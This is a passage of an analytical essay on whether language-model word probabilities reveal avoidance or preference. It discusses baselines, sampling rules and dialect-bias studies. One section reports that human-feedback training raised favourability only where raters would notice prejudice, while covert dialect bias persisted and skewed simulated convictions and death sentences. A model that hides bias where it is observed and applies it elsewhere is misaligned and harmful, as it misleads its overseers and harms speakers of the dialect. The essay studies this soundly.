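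Suppose people complete a sentence with "deportation" if the family are foreign nationals and "eviction" if they are tenants, and a reader has to infer which they are from details earlier in the story. A model that missed the inference would mix its predictions for the two kinds of story. It would give "deportation" too little probability in the immigration story, although the word was neither rare there nor offensive to anyone. The low probability would result from misunderstanding the story, which neither "avoidance" nor "text statistics" describes.

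The experiment shows that a model can have low loss on most patterns and still fail completely on one that depends on meaning. It doesn't show how often this happens in current systems, or that a large model would fail on immigration news. Commercial models have many thousands of times as many parameters as Ranga and colleagues' model, learn from far more varied text, and clearly use details from earlier in a story.

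The small model also made a different kind of error. When every number should have been equally likely, it gave inflated probabilities to "one" through "ten", the multiples of ten, and "one hundred". These are the numbers that appear most often inside longer ones, as "one" does in "one hundred and nine". Ranga and colleagues conclude that models give too much probability to strings that are common as parts of other strings. Their evidence is that the inflated probabilities closely match how often each number appears inside others. They didn't vary those counts independently to test whether the counts caused the inflation.

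If natural language produces the same bias, a word that mostly occurs in fixed phrases could get too much probability when it stands alone. For instance, phrases like "removal proceedings" and "snow removal" might raise the probability of "removal" more than fixed phrases raise that of "deportation". That would look like softening, and a count of how often each word stands alone in such sentences would not predict it. Ranga and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to natural language, but their vocabulary of 37 tokens is far smaller than that of English, so for now this is only a reason for caution.

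### What text statistics can't explain after tuning on ratings

The derivation that supports the sceptic's view applies to pretraining. Preference tuning has a different aim, and its ideal result isn't a copy of any text. Suppose tuning maximises the average score and penalises drift from the earlier model in the usual way, with a penalty of strength β. In the best possible tuned model, each reply's probability is then its earlier probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

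Suppose two replies are identical except that one contains "deportation" and the other "removal". They are equally probable before tuning. Raters score them 1.0 and 1.5 respectively, and β is 0.25. The difference in scores divided by β is 2, so tuning makes the reply with "removal" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. Word counts from the pretraining text would not have predicted this gap. A similar process could explain why some models overuse particular words after preference tuning.

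Ratings are data too, so a sceptic could correctly say that the tuned model has absorbed the statistics of human approval. But that abandons the sceptic's original claim, which was about how often people write a word. If "deportation" has become less probable because raters disliked its bluntness, the model has learned to avoid the word, in the ordinary sense of "avoid", because of how readers react to it.

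A word's probability can also drop after tuning for reasons other than disapproval. Wagner and Abend's coin example shows that rewarding correct answers can concentrate probability on the most common option, and they suggest that this may account for some of the diversity models lose in tuning. If this were the only cause, an uncommon neutral word should lose about as much probability as a charged word that is equally uncommon and fits the sentence equally well. If ratings had penalised the charged word for its connotations, it should lose more than the neutral one.

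## The case that the probability is the model's inclination

On a third reading, a word's probability is itself the model's inclination towards the word, which is what people want to know. If a model gives "deportation" a probability of 0.087 after some text, it will write "deportation" there about 87 times in 1,000, and on this view it is a mistake to look for a further preference that explains the number. The two earlier readings instead treat the probability as evidence of something else, either a learned habit of withholding the word or the habits of the people who wrote the training text.

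### The sampling argument

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) write in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that models compute conditional probabilities in order to sample each token of a response. Sampling means drawing at random, with each token's chance of selection equal to its probability. If a tester ran a model 100,000 times on the same text and counted the next words, each word's share of the total would roughly match the probability the model computed on the first run.

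A press officer who always says "removal" may prefer "deportation" but avoid it because her employer dislikes it. Given more time, or in a private conversation, she might use the other word. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models don't hold words back in this way, and that more time and resources don't help them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take him to mean that a model's design, its parameters and the preceding text completely determine the next-word probabilities. On this reading, the model has no second set of probabilities for the same text that could reflect an unexpressed preference.

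Models often do better when they write out their reasoning before they answer. This doesn't refute the argument, because the reasoning becomes part of the preceding text, so the later probabilities are calculated from a different context. "The model's inclination" therefore means its inclination after one particular text.

An advantage of this reading is that it doesn't depend on what caused the probabilities, although it can't identify the cause either. If Morgin.ai's measurements are correct, the flinching models are less likely than Pythia to write the charged words after those 4,442 texts, whether the reason is filtered training data, cautious newspapers or anything else.

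In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) has a model rate things on a scale by measuring the probability of each number on the scale, and treats the most probable number as the model's preferred response. This keeps information that a single written answer loses. If "4" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.40 (invented figures), an answer of "4" would hide how close the model came to giving a low rating.

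### Asking instead of measuring

By the sampling argument, a model's answer to a question about its preferences is also a sample, drawn after a different text. Asking whether a model avoids "deportation" measures how it answers questions about avoidance, which may have little relation to how it writes about families facing expulsion.

Hu and Levy tested how far the two methods agree on matters of language. In their direct method, they read off the probability of a word or sentence. They compared it with three kinds of prompt that asked for a judgement, such as "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" There were four tasks:

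- predicting the last word of a text, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items from March 2023;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview", with 395 pairs;
- judging single sentences as good or bad English, using 735 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar;
- choosing the better sentence when the prompt shows both members of such a pair.

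They ran these on three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The direct method nearly always did best, and the two methods agreed less as the task or the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. But the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted words best when instructed to, and in a preliminary test of one GPT-3.5 model on pairs of Chinese sentences, the direct method scored 0.6 and the prompts scored 0.8.

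Some of the disagreement may not be a failure of the prompts. Hu and Levy assume that a model that answered perfectly would give the same probabilities whether it continued a sentence or answered a question about the next word. If Wagner and Abend are right that such a question calls for a single best answer, a good model should show some gap in the first task. This objection is much weaker for the tasks with pairs, because concentrating probability on the better option wouldn't turn a right choice into a wrong one.

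The larger limit is that Hu and Levy measured knowledge of language, where one answer is correct, rather than inclinations. Their models are also several generations old. Still, their results establish that a model's probabilities can reflect knowledge of language that its answers don't, so a model's answer that it doesn't avoid a word is weak evidence that this is true.

### The same message in two dialects

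The best-known evidence that probabilities can expose a hidden tendency concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They placed each text in a frame that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word.

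For each adjective, they divided its probability after the African American English text by its probability after the standard one, took the logarithm, and averaged the results over all the pairs of texts.

| Adjective | After African American English | After standard English | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.0200 | 0.0250 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| rude | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

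"Kind" is more than 30 times as probable as "rude" after either text, perhaps only because people write it more. A tester who looked at one column would conclude that the model views everyone favorably. If each probability is the adjective's general frequency multiplied by a factor for how well it suits the context, then dividing the adjective's probability after one text by its probability after the other cancels the general frequency and leaves only the effect of the context. A penalty for being split into several tokens cancels too, if it is the same after both texts. Hofmann and colleagues checked that their score did not depend on how probable an adjective was in a neutral context.

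A shift that affects every adjective does not cancel. After an informal tweet, for instance, a model might expect another kind of word, which would make all adjectives less probable. To measure the strength of a stereotype, Hofmann and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of other adjectives from the average score of the stereotypical ones. The result for GPT-3.5 was 0.187. If the logarithms are natural, the dialect made stereotypical adjectives about 21 per cent more probable relative to the others, a modest but consistent change for individual words.

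The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports tests of 12 versions of five models. The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

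Hofmann and colleagues obtained both lists by measuring the probabilities of adjectives, but they changed the context from a dialect to the name of a group. The result shows that a model can have a favourable inclination in one context and an unfavourable one in a closely related context, so a tester who tries only the first will miss the second. It doesn't show that a model's probabilities reveal what its statements hide, because both lists came from probabilities.

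Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training added human feedback, supports the same conclusion. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of adjectives associated with Black people rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named them explicitly, while adjectives associated with the dialect stayed close to −1.1, with no significant change. Human feedback apparently changed the model's behaviour only where raters would notice prejudice.

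Hofmann and colleagues also had models judge imaginary defendants from a single statement. The models convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. The researchers counted whichever outcome was more probable in each case, after adjusting for how probable each outcome word was without the statement, so a narrow lead counted as much as an overwhelming one. The rates therefore show how often the models leaned towards an outcome, not how often they would produce it if their verdicts were sampled.

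### Newer models, and what matching leaves open

The finding also holds for later models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked ten openly available models about the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. The evidence for Pidgin is somewhat weaker because a language model wrote those versions, although two Nigerian speakers of English checked them.

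In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated tweets in African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when they saw both versions of a tweet together. Asking a model for its ratings can therefore sometimes reveal its bias. Labelling the dialect made the bias worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to earlier work. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a tweet, whereas these prompts showed the tweet and named its dialect.

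Matching two texts does not prove that the intended difference between them caused the result. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one that calls "the rich" ignorant about money and one that says the same of "the poor". They measured how much of the change in the models' predictions came at the words that differed. In the stereotype pairs, those words accounted for at most about half of the change, and even the full stop contributed. This is a concern for tests that score whole sentences, but it applies less to Hofmann and colleagues, who scored only the adjective and found that individual features of the dialect, such as "ain't", each strengthened the stereotype. They also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard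 writing couldn't explain the results.

### One exact text

All these experiments use prompts that someone chose, and each probability is specific to the exact wording of its prompt. Hofmann and colleagues averaged over several frames because, as they acknowledge, small changes to a prompt can alter the numbers unpredictably. If a trivial rewording can change a word's probability, it seems odd to call that probability an inclination of the model.

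Marklová, Milička and colleagues measured how much such changes matter in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026). They had the base model Llama 3.1 8B write the first 100 tokens of poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token as the model produced it. Then they fed the same tokens back after two different openings, one that reworded the request for a poem and one that presented the poem as an existing text and asked for a rating. The poem was identical each time, so only the opening could change the probabilities.

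Rewording the request changed a token's probability by 0.010 on average, while asking for a rating changed it by 0.034. But the 0.010 figure depended on a very close paraphrase. When the researchers used four requests and three ways of asking for an opinion, rewording alone changed the probabilities by up to 0.024, and switching from writing to rating changed them by 0.028 to 0.040. On average, switching the task had about 1.8 times the effect of rewording. This ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned.

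Rewording the prompt matters, but changing what it asks the model to do matters more. The prompt's effect was largest at the start of the poem and faded as the poem supplied more context. This is a problem for fill-in-the-blank tests, because the blank comes early in a short carrier sentence. The result could depend on whether a tester presents "The family faces immediate" as something to write or something to assess.

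Marklová and colleagues are unsure how meaningful the difference is, since the probabilities under the two tasks remained very highly correlated. Their measure, an average of absolute differences, is also insensitive to changes in rare words. A word that falls from 0.0010 to 0.0001 loses nine tenths of its probability but contributes a difference of only 0.0009. Charged words may shift much more, or much less, than the tokens in the study's poem about a hedgehog.

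Someone who holds that the probability is the model's inclination can accept all of this, since a different text is a different situation, and people's word choices also change with the situation. To measure a general inclination, the tester averages over many texts, so the result depends on which texts they include. Suppose "deportation" has a probability of 0.20 in stories about asylum and 0.02 in other stories about families. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.11. If only one story in ten is about asylum, it is 0.038. Both averages are correct, but they describe different uses of the model, and a set of test sentences doesn't show which one applies.

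### Whose inclination?

A base model learns from text by campaigners, officials, novelists and anonymous commenters, and it continues each kind of text in a matching style. When it completes a sentence, the inclination in its answer may belong to the kind of person who would have written that sentence. Drawing on Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds's description of chatbots as playing roles, Marklová and colleagues likewise argue that any apparent intentions belong to the personas a model simulates, not to the model itself.

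A word's probability can change because the model's guess about the writer changes. In an invented example, three kinds of writer might have begun "The family faces immediate". Campaigners would continue with "deportation" 30 per cent of the time, officials 2 per cent and housing advisers 1 per cent. If the model treats the writer as a campaigner with probability 0.2, an official with 0.5 and an adviser with 0.3, the word's probability is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073. If adding "The minister's spokesman said that" to the front changes those three probabilities to 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03, the word's probability falls to about 0.025. A tester could easily mistake this almost threefold drop for a flinch, even though none of the imagined writers has changed how often they use the word.

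The same doubt applies to the dialect experiments. The frame "a person who says … tends to be" prompts the model to write like someone who generalises about people from a tweet, and such writers may be more prejudiced than most. Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, including posts that mock the dialect. The model may therefore be copying its corpus accurately, as the sceptic would expect, and also be inclined to describe speakers of the dialect unfairly. If a screening system rejects an applicant because of this prejudice, the applicant is harmed wherever the prejudice came from.

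That is also the best reply to the objection. The model supplies both the mixture of writers and each writer's words, and readers see the result. "The model's inclination" is a fair name for that output, as long as nobody takes it to mean the model's own opinion. The name fits an instruction-tuned model better, because training has made one character, the assistant, the usual speaker. But a sentence fragment alone may not bring out that character. The base model that Marklová and colleagues used seldom wrote a poem unless they marked the text as an exchange between a user and an assistant.

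The team that wanted to bet on Karoline Leavitt's words needed to know which words she was inclined to use. A model that softened her vocabulary imitated her poorly, whatever it might have written in another voice.

### What the sampling rule changes

The sampling argument also assumes that software draws words with the probabilities the model computes, but often it doesn't. UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Visualizing LLMs response uncertainty* (2024) describes picking the most probable token as the normal case, which a setting called temperature can modify. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability towards the most probable words, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Another common setting, top-k, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities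 to sum to 1.

The rules give each word the following chance of appearing in the text when applied to the invented scores from the first table (3, 2, 1 and 0).

| Sampling rule | financial | eviction | deportation | danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
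| Always the most probable token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model. In 1,000 continuations, it would write "deportation" about 87 times at temperature 1, 16 times at 0.5, 167 times at 2, and never under the last two rules.

Low temperatures also magnify differences between words. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio between two words' probabilities is the square of the original ratio, so "eviction" goes from 2.7 times as probable as "deportation" to 7.4 times. If training had made a charged word three times less probable relative to a milder one, users of a service running at 0.5 would see a ninefold change. A small reduction in the raw probabilities could therefore be conspicuous in practice. But if the software always picks the most probable word, even a large reduction would make no difference when the charged word wouldn't have come first anyway.

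The identity holds if it is applied to the model and its sampling rule together. Anyone who has all the scores can calculate the chances under any sampling rule, as in the table. Outsiders usually can't do this for commercial chatbots, whose developers may disclose neither the scores nor the settings. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

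### Why an inclination is not yet a preference

When the exact text and the sampling rule are fixed, the probability of a word is the model's inclination to produce it, and the model has no separate, truer preference for that text. Defenders of this view are wrong, however, to conclude that there is nothing more to ask. A preference has to hold across contexts, so it would show up only as a pattern in the probabilities from many of them.

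Abdullah and Orji's results for Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in Nigerian schools and official life, show that a probability can correctly describe what a model is inclined to write after one prompt without showing a general preference. When the prompt concerned a prospective tenant, the models favoured speakers of Nigerian Standard English over speakers of standard American English. As the relationship became more personal, the models began to disfavour them. A tester who had used only the tenant prompt would have been wrong to conclude that the models prefer Nigerian Standard English in general.

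## Which baseline a word should be compared with

A tester can call a pattern across many prompts a preference only if they know what probabilities a model without that preference would give. The April 2026 test compared each charged word's probability with the probability the word "deserves". One of readers' first questions was where the "deserved" probability comes from.

### Objections to the "deserved" probability

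One commenter in the Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces asked what probability a word should have based on fluency. They searched Google for the exact phrase "the family faces immediate" and reported that the results continued with "eviction", "grief", "challenges", "financial" and "uncertainty". Their list doesn't include "deportation". A handful of search results can't show how often each word follows the phrase, but they are a reason to doubt that a fluent model should give "deportation" a high probability there.

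The commenter who got "eviction" from Claude Opus 4.7 thought it was as good an answer as "deportation". If so, both words are fluent enough to be acceptable, but fluency doesn't determine whether they should be equally probable or one should be nine times as probable as the other.

Someone else asked for a control category that nobody would expect a model to avoid, such as foods. If "sausage", "juice", "cauliflower" and "burrito" also score above zero, either the method is faulty or zero is the wrong score to expect from a model that avoids nothing.

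Another commenter doubted that fluency is neutral, because it includes "what we are forced to say even when we don't mean to". They cited a speech in which the American football player Harrison Butker tried to defy political correctness but still said "homemaker" rather than "housewife". If most speakers soften their language in this way, the softer word is the fluent one, and a model that softens its language as much as they do will show no shortfall.

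### Counts from a corpus

The most direct baseline is a count of how often "deportation" follows "The family faces immediate" in a large collection of text, as a share of all the times that phrase appears. This holds the preceding words constant and doesn't depend on any model's probabilities. But the commenter who asked about the deserved probability had already objected that counts would privilege one corpus over the others. Newspapers and internet forums would give different shares, and there is no more reason to treat one as the deserved probability than the other.

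Most carrier sentences are also too rare to count, so researchers count shorter sequences. A 5-gram model, for example, predicts each word from the four words before it. That covers all of "The family faces immediate", but only "to the airport for" in the better carrier suggested earlier, "After he lost his asylum appeal, officers took him to the airport for". The baseline therefore leaves out the asylum appeal, which makes "deportation" the obvious choice. The baseline probability of "deportation" would be very low, so a language model that had merely understood the sentence would seem to favour the word.

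*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared such counts with the words people choose when they complete a sentence. It measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation with people's answers was 0.01 for the frequency of the single word and 0.18 for scores from a 5-gram model built on Wikipedia. It reached 0.38 for the probabilities from a language model. On this evidence, counts are a worse guide to which word fits than the probabilities they are supposed to check. Wikipedia is narrower than the text most models learn from, though, so counts from a broader corpus might do better.

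Larger models also followed the counts less closely. The correlation with the 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. A tester who used counts as the baseline would therefore expect larger departures from that baseline in larger models, even if none of the models avoided any words.

### People's answers to the same blank

If fluency means what sounds right to people, the tester can ask people to fill in the blank, which psychologists call the cloze task. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who answer with that word. This baseline holds the sentence constant and reflects everything readers understand about it, including the asylum appeal, which a 5-gram model does not use.

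*Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared several models with people on 3,085 English sentences, each missing its last word and with at least 100 human answers. Because the blank comes at the end, a generative model gets the same text as the participants. Most of the models gave people's answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M, a small model from the same family as the reference model in the April 2026 test, ranked the most popular human answer first only 28 per cent of the time.

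One of the sentences was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People's most common answer was "hive", followed by "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". GPT-2's five most probable words included "black" and "bad", and Pythia-160M's included "new". These words fit if a noun follows, but the participants were giving the last word of the sentence. Part of the shortfall on "hive" therefore has the same cause as the problem with "financial".

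Jacobs and Grobol repeated the comparison in 2026 with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models matched people better, but when about three quarters of the participants gave the same word, the best Pythia model tested gave it a probability of about 0.25 on average. The fit was reasonably good for words that almost everyone or almost no one chose, and worst in between. The leading systems of 2026 are far larger, and this experiment can't show how close they come to people's answers.

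To remove the effect of words like "black", Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only the answers people had given. They report that the model still assigned too little probability to most of these answers and perhaps slightly too much to the most popular ones. After rescaling, the model's probabilities and people's each add up to one, so if the model gives some answers too little, it must give others too much. The rescaled result is evidence that the model divides probability among people's answers differently from the way people do, but not that it gives all of them too little.

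Tokenisation doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers scored only the first token of each human answer, so a model got full credit for "was" when the human answer was "wasp". If anything, this raised the models' scores.

The cloze task itself may explain part of the gap between people's answers and the models' probabilities. Each participant gives one answer, presumably the best they can think of. Suppose a word follows some sentence in a quarter of the texts where it could appear, and no other word is nearly as common. Three quarters of participants might still choose that word, giving it a cloze probability of 0.75, although 0.25 is the better estimate of how often people write it. This can't explain the whole gap, because the models also rank words in the wrong order, and choosing the favourite more often wouldn't by itself change which word is the favourite.

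Human answers have two further weaknesses as a baseline for charged words. Participants may hold back a slur or a harsh political term because researchers will read it, so the baseline would include the avoidance it is meant to detect. The baseline is also too coarse for uncommon words. With 100 answers, the smallest share above zero is 1 per cent, and a word that nobody gives could still have a true share of up to about 3 per cent. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) gives this low resolution as one reason why language model probabilities predict reading effort better than cloze probabilities do.

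The fall from 0.75 to 0.25 is a factor of three, and it occurs for words in ordinary sentences like the one about bees. Testers who used human answers as the baseline and found the same gap for "deportation" might have called it a flinch. They would first need to show that the gap is larger for charged words than for words like "hive".

### Sentences that state the chances

For a few sentences, the tester can calculate the right probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences that include the numbers needed to do so. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to fill in the colour of the marble he takes. The probability of "red" should be just over 50 per cent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 per cent.

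That leaves at most 0.3 per cent for "blue", which should have had 49.7 per cent, more than 160 times as much. Yet nobody has a reason to train a model to avoid the word.

A model that aims for the single best answer should choose "red", since there is one more red marble, so in this example the model could be doing a different task rather than making an error. But the researchers had instructed the chat models to match the numbers in the text, and the models also made errors that aiming for the best answer would not explain. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first colour in the sentence, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. GPT-4o-mini's choices also depended on the specific colours. It tended to choose the colour with more marbles when "white" came first, and the first colour when "white" came second.

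The team tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on marbles and on short stories, including one about lightning striking a tree in a grove of spruce and cedar. A crude rule that always gives 70 per cent to the more numerous option came closer to the right probabilities than any model. For the models that had both base and instruction-tuned versions, tuning made the probabilities much more lopsided. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, fell to about half of what the stated chances required.

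A tester who knows the correct probability can therefore tell that a model's probability is too low, but not whether the cause is the word's position in the sentence, the word itself or the general effect of tuning. The tester could adapt these sentences to charged vocabulary by describing a clerk who draws one file at random from 50 marked "deportation" and 50 marked "eviction". They would have to average the results over both orders of the two words and run the same test with pairs of harmless words. Even then, the prompt would already contain the charged word, so the test would measure whether the model repeats the word, not whether it would introduce it.

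### The word's own probability in a generic context

Another approach takes the baseline from the tested model. The tester divides the word's probability in the specific sentence by its probability in a bland context where almost any word would fit.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed this to deal with synonyms. Its example is a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the right choice, but a language model also gives probability to answers that aren't on the list, and "bathtub" takes much of the probability that the model gives to baths. The paper calls this rivalry between wordings surface form competition. It can make "puddle" more probable than "whirlpool bath" even though the model gives baths as a whole a far higher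 probability than puddles.

Their score for an answer is

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic context)

For this kind of question, the generic context is just "? the answer is:". The logarithm of the score is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability in the generic context | Score |
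|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 500 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 400 |
| puddle | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 100 |

"Puddle" is five times as probable as "whirlpool bath" after the question, but the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" four times as much as that of "puddle". Comparing these increases means "whirlpool bath" isn't ranked lower just because it is an unusual name for a bath.

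Holtzman and colleagues tried the score on 13 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. Depending on the model, it was best or tied for best on 62 to 87 per cent of the sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33 to 58 per cent on one set of school science questions but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on an easier set. Many of the right answers in the easier set are stock phrases that are probable in any context, so the division penalises them.

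To check that competition between wordings was the cause, the researchers reversed some of the questions. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave a higher probability to "it was crowded" than to the more sensible "it was 3 AM". When the researchers put each reason first and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after it, the probability was higher after "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 was now scoring the same words both times, so alternative wordings could not put one option at a disadvantage. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" greatly lowered the probability of the reason in the original order, but barely changed the probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed order.

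However, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the division is not guaranteed to give the same result as adding the probabilities of every wording of an idea. An answer that suits many different questions has a high generic probability, so the division lowers its score even when it is right.

They also found a way to calculate the most probability that unlisted synonyms could have. If the listed answers have a total probability of A, the synonyms can have at most 1 − A. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. When the researchers included the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition from synonyms could have changed an instruction-tuned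 model's choice in at most 5 per cent of cases.

In those conditions, the division mostly lowers accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions and found that dividing always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options. But the two strongest models, both instruction-tuned, did best when the prompt included the options, and dividing generally made them less accurate with those prompts. A fill-in-the-blank test is more like the prompts without options. The limit on synonyms is also of little use in such a test. If "deportation" has a probability of 0.08 and "eviction" has 0.12, any amount of the remaining 0.80 could belong to "removal" and "expulsion".

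For charged words, dividing by the probability in a generic context controls for how common the word is in general and for much of the effect of how the tokeniser splits it. The serious drawback is that this misses avoidance that is equally strong in every context. Suppose a model with no aversion to "deportation" gives it a probability of 0.08 in the carrier sentence and 0.0004 in a generic context, for a score of 200. A second model has learned to give the word a quarter of that probability everywhere, so it gives 0.02 and 0.0001, and its score is also 200. The method can detect only avoidance that is stronger in the carrier sentence than in the generic context, which is at least the pattern to expect from deliberate avoidance.

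Dividing by a baseline can also correct too much. Researchers who study grammar often divide a sentence's probability by the combined frequency of its words, which is the same as subtracting the logarithm of that frequency from the logarithm of the probability. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) multiplied the logarithm of the frequency by a weight, which the usual method fixes at 1, and chose the weight that best predicted human ratings of 1,450 sentences. The best weight was below 1 for every model and tended to be lower for larger ones, which are better at predicting rare words from context.

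The size of the weight matters a great deal for rare words. Suppose two words have the same probability in a carrier sentence, but one is 100 times rarer in general. The rarer word scores 100 times higher with a weight of 1, but only 10 times higher with a weight of 0.5. The weights that Tjuatja and colleagues found are for the acceptability of whole sentences, so a tester can't assume they apply to single words. But dividing by the full generic probability may make rare charged words look more favoured than they are, and the tester could then miss a real shortfall.

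### Another model as the baseline

The April 2026 test's comparison with Pythia-12b keeps the word and the sentence the same but does not control for other differences between the models, such as training text and size. Jacobs and Grobol compared Pythia models trained on the same collection of text, and the models' agreement with people still varied with the number of parameters.

A better baseline for an instruction-tuned model is its own base version, which normally has the same tokeniser, size and pretraining text. Any difference between the two then comes from the later training. Comparing them can't show what the model learned to avoid during pretraining, because both versions would share that avoidance. It also can't separate avoidance from the skewed probabilities that tuning produced even for marbles.

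### Neutral control words

The commenter's request for foods leads to a more general solution. With any reference model, the tester can measure how much a harmless word's probability falls between the two models and subtract that from the fall in the charged word's probability.

Suppose the reference model gives "deportation" a probability of 0.08 and the tested model gives it a quarter of that, 0.02. This is a shortfall of 2 bits, since each bit is a halving. The control word, "eviction," has a probability of 0.12 in the reference model. The table shows two possible results for it in the tested model.

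| Word | Reference model | Tested model | Shortfall | Corrected shortfall of "deportation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deportation | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2 bits | – |
| eviction, first case | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| eviction, second case | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In the first case, the probabilities of both words fell by three quarters, so the drop is not specific to "deportation". In the second, the probability of "eviction" did not change, so the whole drop for "deportation" still needs to be explained.

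In general, let R be a word's probability in the reference model and M its probability in the tested model, both at the same blank. For a target word t and a control word c,

corrected shortfall = log₂(R(t) / M(t)) − log₂(R(c) / M(c))

The same quantity can be written another way:

corrected shortfall = log₂(R(t) / R(c)) − log₂(M(t) / M(c))

The second version shows that the correction works so well against strong competitors because every other word in the vocabulary cancels out in a ratio of two words' probabilities. If the tested model gives "financial" a very high probability after "The family faces immediate", the probabilities of "deportation" and "eviction" both fall by the same factor, so the corrected shortfall doesn't change. The tester no longer has to decide how much probability "financial" or "deportation" should have.

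Economists call this kind of design difference in differences. Its central assumption is that, without avoidance, the probabilities of the target and the control would have changed by the same factor. Suppose the reference model's training text contained so many immigration stories that "deportation" became four times as probable at this blank, while "eviction" was unaffected. The corrected shortfall would be 2 bits even if neither model avoided anything. A good control therefore has to appear about as often as the target, and in similar contexts, in both models' training text. It also has to fit the blank about as well and take a similar number of tokens. Testers usually can't check the training text of commercial models.

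The control word must also be neutral, and "eviction" is a doubtful choice because it is harsh too. A model that had learned to soften all harsh language might reduce the probability of both words by a factor of four, and the correction would then hide the avoidance completely.

A milder synonym is also unsuitable, because it can gain the probability that the harsh word loses. Suppose "deportation" loses 0.06, a fall of 2 bits, and "removal" gains all of it, rising from 0.06 in the reference model to 0.12 in the tested model. The control then has a shortfall of −1 bit, so the corrected shortfall is 3 bits. That figure helps show whether the model replaces harsh words with mild ones, but it exaggerates the fall of the harsh word itself.

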